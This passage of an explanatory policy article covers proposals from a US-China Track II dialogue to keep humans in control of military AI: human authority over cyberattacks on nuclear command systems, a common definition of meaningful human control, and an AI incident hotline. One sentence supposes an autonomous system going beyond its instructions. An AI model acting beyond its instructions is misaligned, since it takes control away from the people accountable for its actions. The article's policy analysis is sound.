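Experts from the two countries have proposed more specific limits than their governments have. Since 2019, Brookings and Zhou's centre at Tsinghua have run a Track II dialogue, in which scholars and former officials talk outside official negotiations. It had met 14 times by June 2026, according to the Chinese edition of the Tsinghua collection. The collection has five authors, and Zhou is not one of them.

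Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at Brookings, and Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, took part in the dialogue. In September 2026 they published recommendations in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. AsiaOne reported that month that neither government had publicly endorsed their ideas.

Sisson argues that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system could malfunction, go beyond its instructions or fall under an intruder's control, and the country under attack might not be able to tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered. The Lima agreement does not cover such attacks because it applies only to decisions to use nuclear weapons.

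Jiang proposes that the two governments bar AI from deciding independently on the use of nuclear weapons and from attacking nuclear command systems autonomously. He would also protect energy, finance and healthcare systems. The first limit is close to what Biden and Xi accepted, and Zhou's April 2024 call to keep AI out of nuclear weapons clearly supports it. That call might also cover attacks on command systems if Zhou meant it broadly, but he has not discussed cyberattacks. The larger difference is that Sisson and Jiang try to limit what AI may do, while Zhou's most developed proposal would limit what governments may do, whether or not they use AI.

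Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same phrase to justify different degrees of autonomy. Even scholars have found this difficult. According to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, the Track II teams decided to write separate American and Chinese glossaries so that each side would know what the other meant. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) reports that, as of October 2025, they had not agreed on a common glossary and the American one did not include "meaningful human control". Zhou ran into a similar difficulty at the Pentagon, where both delegations accepted that maritime law existed but disagreed about what it allowed.

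Jiang's last proposal is a military hotline for AI incidents. One country's defensive software might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. Over the hotline, the first government could say that the action was accidental or unauthorised, or that it was still investigating.

That would help only if someone answered and the other side believed the explanation. Carla Freeman of the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies doubts the value of the existing military hotline because Chinese officials refused to take American calls during the spy balloon incident of February 2023, AsiaOne reported. She argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak to the Americans until the top leadership has decided on a response, which may take days. In the crisis that Sisson and Jiang fear, leaders might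 have only minutes. Zhou spent much of his career in the military offices that handle foreign contacts and could address this objection with some authority, but he does not appear to have done so.
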